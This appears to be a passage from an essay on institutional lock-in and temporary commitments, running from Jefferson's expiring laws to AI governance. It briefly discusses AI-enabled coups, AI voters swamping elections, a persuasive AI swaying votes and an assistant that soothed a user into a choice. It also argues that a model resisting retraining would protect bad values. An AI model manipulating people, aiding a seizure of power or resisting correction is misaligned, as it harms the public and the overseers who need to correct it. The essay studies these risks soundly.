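| Equal shares for everyone alive | People who will have no power later still own something | A fairer division that people think of later, including one that gives the unborn a share | Buy up shares before anyone knows what they are worth |
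| No settlement without agreement | The stars stay unclaimed while people think | Settlements that would have gone well | Veto every rival's plans, or call a settlement ship a research mission |
| An elected assembly | Losers can try again, and someone can answer questions nobody foresaw | Good results that most voters reject | Create new voters, or control who counts the votes |
| Expiry after twenty years | Later people can easily drop a bad rule | Promises that need to last longer than twenty years | Take something during those years that no later vote can take back |

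Fixing an outcome is the most helpful option for people who expect to be weak later, because they get their share without having to win any future vote. But it also depends most on the negotiators' present judgement.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, Thomas Jefferson argued that no society can make a perpetual constitution, or even a perpetual law, because the earth belongs to the living. He wanted every law to expire after nineteen years. He based this limit on mortality tables, which implied that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about eighteen years and eight months. After nineteen years, most of the people who could have agreed to a law would be dead, and enforcing it would be "an act of force and not of right".

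Although the living can repeal any law they dislike, Jefferson argued that this power isn't equivalent to having laws expire, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can stop a majority from using it. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose that passing, repealing or renewing a law requires the agreement of two chambers and a president, each equally likely to favour or oppose the law, independently of the others.

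Chance that a permanent law survives: 1 − (1/2)³ = 7/8

Chance that an expiring law survives: (1/2)³ = 1/8

The politicians and their opinions are the same in both cases. The expiry date only changes which side wins when they disagree.

Madison replied to Jefferson in February 1790 that some debts, such as those taken on to fight off an invasion, benefit the people who will have to repay them. He added that a government that kept expiring might never gain the respect that comes with age, and that property that depended on its laws would lose value as the expiry date approached. He also thought that people who leave a law in place can be taken to accept it. Without an assumption like this, even majority rule would need the consent of each person who came of age. Jefferson's scheme has the same problem, since someone who turned 21 the day after a vote would be 40 before the next one.

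Legislatures now apply Jefferson's idea to single laws through sunset clauses. An American ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004, after ten years, because Congress didn't renew it. But when surveillance powers under the Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire, Congress made most of them permanent.

### Temporary commitments for an age of AI

MacAskill wants to revive the practice because AI could make commitments that nobody can later escape. Forethought proposes that major new laws and institutions should need reauthorisation after a set period, especially where people don't yet know enough to choose well. MacAskill's examples are the rights of AI systems, the use of resources in space, and the governance of any national or international project to build AGI.

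His precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements. Five years later they started to negotiate definitive ones, which came into force four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

A law could also expire after the world's AI systems have used a set amount of computation, rather than after a set number of years. Suppose a law lasts until they have used twenty times as much computation as they used in its first year. If use stays constant, the law lasts twenty years. If use doubles every year, the running total, in units of the first year's use, is 1, 3, 7, 15 and then 31, so the law expires during the fifth year. People would therefore reconsider the law sooner if AI sped up history. However, whoever owned the most computers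 could also make a law they disliked expire sooner by using more computation.

### A dictatorship with an expiry date

The Enabling Act of March 1933, which allowed Hitler's cabinet to make laws without parliament, had a sunset clause that would end it in April 1937 unless parliament renewed it. Parliament did renew it, because by then the Nazis, whom the clause was supposed to restrain, controlled parliament and had banned every other party.

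The Act had also passed with the two-thirds majority that the Weimar constitution required for amendments, although the government had first arrested Communist deputies or kept them away. When West Germans drafted the Basic Law in 1949, they protected some principles from amendment by any majority. Article 79(3) forbids amendments that affect the principles of human dignity and of a democratic, social and federal state, or that abolish the states or their role in making national laws.

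The clause closes one legal route to dictatorship, though a government willing to break the law can still ignore it. But it also prevents Germans from abolishing the federal states by amendment, even if nearly everyone wants to and nobody's dignity is at risk. And it gives great power to the judges who decide what dignity and democracy require, so a government that packed the constitutional court could use the clause for other purposes.

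Even these clauses may not be permanent. Under Article 146, the Basic Law ends when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. Lawyers disagree about whether the new constitution would have to respect the same principles.

### Ten thousand years of debate

Proponents of the *long reflection* want to combine a ban on irreversible actions, such as spreading to the stars, with a very loose procedure. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero, then spend a long time working out what is valuable before the ban was lifted. In 2018 MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. If civilisation lasts a billion years, that would be like one person spending seven hours of an eighty-year life on the question.

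Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, reports that other proponents have suggested a long reflection lasting anywhere from centuries to a million years, and calls the whole proposal "spectacularly bad". The practical difficulty is that one impatient group could launch its ships while everyone else was still deliberating. A reader of MichaelA's collection asked how anyone could prevent that without a totalitarian world government.

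MichaelA replies that people would only have to avoid actions that might be major, irreversible mistakes. He quotes Ord, who expects life and progress in most areas to continue, much as they did during the Renaissance. MichaelA concedes that nobody has a detailed plan for stopping the impatient group, but he says a civilisation that had made itself safe from extinction would probably have solved much of that problem already.

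That seems only partly right. Preventing extinction might require controlling a few kinds of weapons and pathogens. Far more actions can change values irreversibly. Farming and contraception both did, though neither looked like a decision about humanity's future. A short list of acts forbidden during a long reflection would therefore miss some important ones, and catching them would require much wider controls.

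*The Long (Self-)Correction* raises a different doubt, that the proposal treats a lack of time as people's main problem. If people have flaws that make them unsafe overseers of powerful AI, extra centuries may not help. For example, the Marin trustee who dismissed any essay she was already inclined to disagree with became more extreme as she read more.

### A waystation

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of viatopia, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". Lost hikers can see the point of climbing to higher ground even if they don't know where they should end up. MacAskill thinks a society can similarly seek wealth, knowledge, peace and a low risk of catastrophe before it knows how it will use them. He thinks it should also keep many futures possible and help good arguments win over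 time.

He contrasts this with designing a utopia, which has a bad record, and with fixing the most urgent problem each time. He says the second approach gives a society no way to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom.

The newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines a viatopia more exactly in its notes, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means better than 99.99% of the ways things could go. If that outcome scores 100, a society with a 60% chance of 100 and a 40% chance of 0 qualifies, with an expected score of 60, but a society certain to reach 45 doesn't. According to the notes, people with superintelligent help might not need to spend much calendar time reflecting.

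The last condition on MacAskill's list is that a viatopia be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn its arrangements. So a viatopia has to fix something, but he leaves open, for later work, which arrangements deserve that protection.

### The case for adapting what we have

*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that humanity already has the right institutions for the far future, namely markets under democratic government. It compares writers who fear lock-in to Marx, who correctly saw that industry was concentrating wealth and pushing wages down but didn't foresee that voters would create welfare states and break up monopolies.

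Goldstein and Salib's most relevant argument is that democracy lets voters correct errors without knowing which policy is best. Voters only have to notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge. Goldstein and Salib expect this to matter more in future, because people will be less certain which policies work and a dictator might live for thousands of years. However, the history of liberal democracy includes the Weimar Republic as well as the welfare state, and German voters in 1933 lost the power to remove their government before they could use it again.

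Some critics worry that the long reflection sounds liberal but would require illiberal policies. At 3% growth a year, an economy becomes about 370 times larger in 200 years. To spend those two centuries preparing for such a transformation, people would first have to stop it from happening, perhaps by banning AI development and space settlement. If the reflection is only the debate that free societies have held for centuries, its proponents aren't proposing anything new.

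An AI system might do all the reflecting in an hour. Goldstein and Salib ask whether people would then have to obey its conclusions, which would be illiberal, or could ignore them, in which case the reflection might achieve little. MacAskill had already rejected the first option in 2018, calling it reckless to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He wanted them to offer arguments and leave the judgements to people.

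Ord's answer that most of life would carry on also suggests a middle course, in which the economy grows but nobody may claim other star systems yet. Goldstein and Salib would dislike even that. They would hand out property rights in space early, possibly to whoever arrives first, and let trade move the resources to the people who can use them best. They point out that Rockefeller's early lead in oil didn't last.

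MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that trade might not help here. If two groups each want as many galaxies as possible, value every galaxy equally and don't mind waiting, one can gain only what the other loses. Goldstein and Salib reply that the groups could still specialise, with one designing better engines and the other better computers. Both would gain, because every year of delay puts more of the universe out of reach. Trade could therefore make both groups richer, but that doesn't mean the first owner's share would shrink. If one group holds 90% of the galaxies and new technology doubles what everyone can do with theirs, that group still holds 90%.

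### Twenty per cent of a wonderful future

Their objection to viatopia rests on a choice between two plans. In the first, a small group of people with good morals seizes power and ends democracy, with a 20% chance of producing a society worth 50% of the best possible. The second keeps markets and democracy and is certain to produce a society worth 45% of the best possible.

Expected value of the coup: 0.2 × 50% = 10%

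Expected value of keeping democracy: 1 × 45% = 45%

Only the coup offers any chance of a viatopia, since 45% falls short of the threshold. Goldstein and Salib say they aren't sure which plan a believer in viatopia should choose.

The example is a good warning against treating a threshold as a goal. But MacAskill's definition doesn't imply that anyone should maximise the chance of crossing the threshold, and someone who compared expected values would keep democracy. Also, according to the notes to his essay, an outcome means a society's whole history, so people can hold that a future reached through a dictator's seizure of power is never near-best. Someone who cares only about where society ends up can't make that reply.

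In practice, the two sides want many of the same things. MacAskill's first proposal for keeping options open is to prevent AI-enabled coups, and Goldstein and Salib praise it.

They disagree more about lock-in. Goldstein and Salib observe that Finnveden and colleagues' scenario needs an institution with uncontested military and economic power, which has never existed. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights all exist to prevent such an institution. Goldstein and Salib see no reason why rival groups in a free society would agree to create one, which is a fair point as long as those groups are free to refuse.

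In Forethought's *Liberalism Forever*, an interview about the paper, Goldstein and Salib also discuss how AGI could make autocracy more competitive. A ruler with loyal AI officials and soldiers would no longer need human supporters. Their argument for democracy assumes that leaders must keep a large coalition satisfied, so it would fail in an AI-enabled coup, where lock-in is most likely to begin.

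They also doubt that lock-in would matter much to their case, because markets give people what they want even if everyone's values stay selfish. They admit this depends on measuring welfare by how well people satisfy their preferences. By that measure, the assistant that soothed Alice into ordering fast food served her well.

### What even liberals would entrench

Goldstein and Salib accept that democracy will need new rules if AI systems can vote. In a country with 100 million human voters, a company that ran 101 million AI voters with its own opinions could win every election. They suggest several remedies:

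- deny the vote to AI systems that only do a particular person's bidding;
- cap the share of votes that AI systems can cast;
- limit how fast AI systems reproduce, or require random variation in the political views of new ones;
- install basic liberal values in new AI systems.

A cap would help but would still leave AI voters with influence. If the cap were 10% of all votes, and AI voters reached it and all backed one candidate, that candidate would need only about 44% of the human vote to win (40 of the remaining 90 percentage points).

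Many of these rules, they say, would have to be constitutional, so that an ordinary majority can't change them. So a proposal to leave the future to markets and votes would still fix part of the procedure. The last remedy would also fix a value in the voters themselves. This resembles what MacAskill's dictator does when he designs subjects to support him sincerely, except that the remedy would install tolerance instead of obedience. Anyone who thinks this difference makes the remedy acceptable has already chosen a value to preserve.

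Ord noticed the same difficulty. In a note that MichaelA quotes, he considers the principle that the only thing to lock in is minimising lock-in. He calls it elegant but thinks people could probably do better by delaying dangerous choices or requiring a large majority for them.

A rule that limits what a majority can do must also be protected from repeal by that majority. Suppose a constitution requires a two-thirds majority to cancel elections but lets a simple majority change that clause. A party with 51% can repeal the clause and then cancel the elections. Article 79(3) of the German Basic Law, which puts certain principles beyond amendment, doesn't list itself among them, though most constitutional lawyers read it as if it did. Another clause could protect the first, and so on, but they all depend on people being willing to obey them.

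Delay can help keep them willing. If each generation had a 1% chance of voting to end all future revision, and one such vote were final, the risk would reach about 63% over a hundred generations, as it did for the emergency laws. In Sweden, two parliaments must approve a constitutional amendment, with an election between their votes. If two generations in a row similarly had to vote to end revision, the risk would fall to about 1%, assuming the two votes are independent. But a persuasive AI system or a decades-long war might sway both generations.

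### May the living bind the unborn?

If Jefferson was right, even a well-designed delay wrongs later people, because it makes them wait for something they want. But a generation that passed no lasting laws would still leave its successors with debts, exhausted mines, and machines it can't take back. It will inevitably shape their choices, but it can avoid adding restrictions that serve none of their purposes.

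Lukas Gloor, a writer on reducing future suffering whom MichaelA quotes, thinks people overrate the argument for leaving every question to wiser descendants. In his view, most of the worst outcomes are already unlikely if careful and compassionate people control the future. The danger lies in futures where events pass a point of no return and such people never get to decide.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that later people will decide together and a 30% chance that one faction will take control first. Leaving every question open serves later people well in the first case but doesn't help them in the second. A ban on armies of AI systems loyal to a single person would restrict them very little in the first case and might stop the faction in the second. If it did, later people would have more choices than they would without the ban.

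This justifies binding them only by rules that stop some people from taking the decision away from everyone else, not by rules that fix how the galaxies are divided or what a good life contains. Such rules also need an enforcer, who may become a danger too. Forethought makes this point about plans for one country or one joint project to lead AI development so that the leader can go slowly. The leader might use its power to rule, so MacAskill prefers versions that divide control among several companies or countries.

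### Who may rewrite an AI system's values?

AI companies have begun to make these choices on a smaller scale, in documents that describe how their models should behave. MacAskill expects the choices to matter much more if one project builds superintelligence. The project would have to decide whom the system obeys or which constitution it follows, and the most obvious approach is to give its governing board final authority, including over changes to that constitution.

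Current practice is close to that. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The company expects to revise it and asks Claude models for their views. The constitution also sets a few absolute limits, including a ban on helping anyone, even Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024 and keeps past versions public. The Spec includes some rules that neither users nor the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override. In 2025, OpenAI asked about a thousand people in different countries how models should behave and adopted some of their suggestions.

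So both companies consult others but make the decisions themselves. In the terms of the space treaty, each company fixes its strictest prohibitions for the model and its users but keeps the ability to revise them. Neither Anthropic's January 2026 constitution nor the Model Spec as it stood in 2025 required a fixed waiting period or a vote by outsiders before a revision.

While nobody is sure what the documents should say, there is a good reason for a company to keep the ability to retrain its model. A company that finds a harmful mistake needs to correct it quickly, and a model that resisted correction would protect bad values as firmly as good ones. But anyone who gained control of the company would gain the same ability. A model's refusal to help its maker seize power would last only until the maker retrained it, so lasting restraint has to come from outside the company, from bodies such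 as courts, regulators or independent auditors.

A company can quickly revise a public commitment. Google's 2018 AI Principles listed uses the company would not pursue, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance, and in February 2025 Google removed the list. The principles governed the company's conduct rather than the training of a particular model, but Google was as free to rewrite them as a developer is to rewrite a document used in training.

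Rewriting an AI system's instructions doesn't undo the effects of the old ones. Suppose a benefits agency spends five years using a system whose instructions favour very literal readings of the law, and the company that developed it then decides this was a mistake. The company can change the text in an afternoon, but it still has to train a new model, and the agency has to adopt it. Anyone who downloaded the old model can keep running it. The agency may already have decided 50,000 claims, and if it wrongly refused one in ten, it has 5,000 families to find. Judges may have cited some of those decisions, and the staff who once did the work may have left.

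The system's users may have changed too. Officials who have read literal interpretations every day for five years may now think the literal reading is what the law means, and they will help judge whether the new model is an improvement. An expiry date on the document wouldn't prevent any of this. The agency would do better to record which version of the model decided each claim, and to have some experienced staff keep deciding a random sample of claims without the model.
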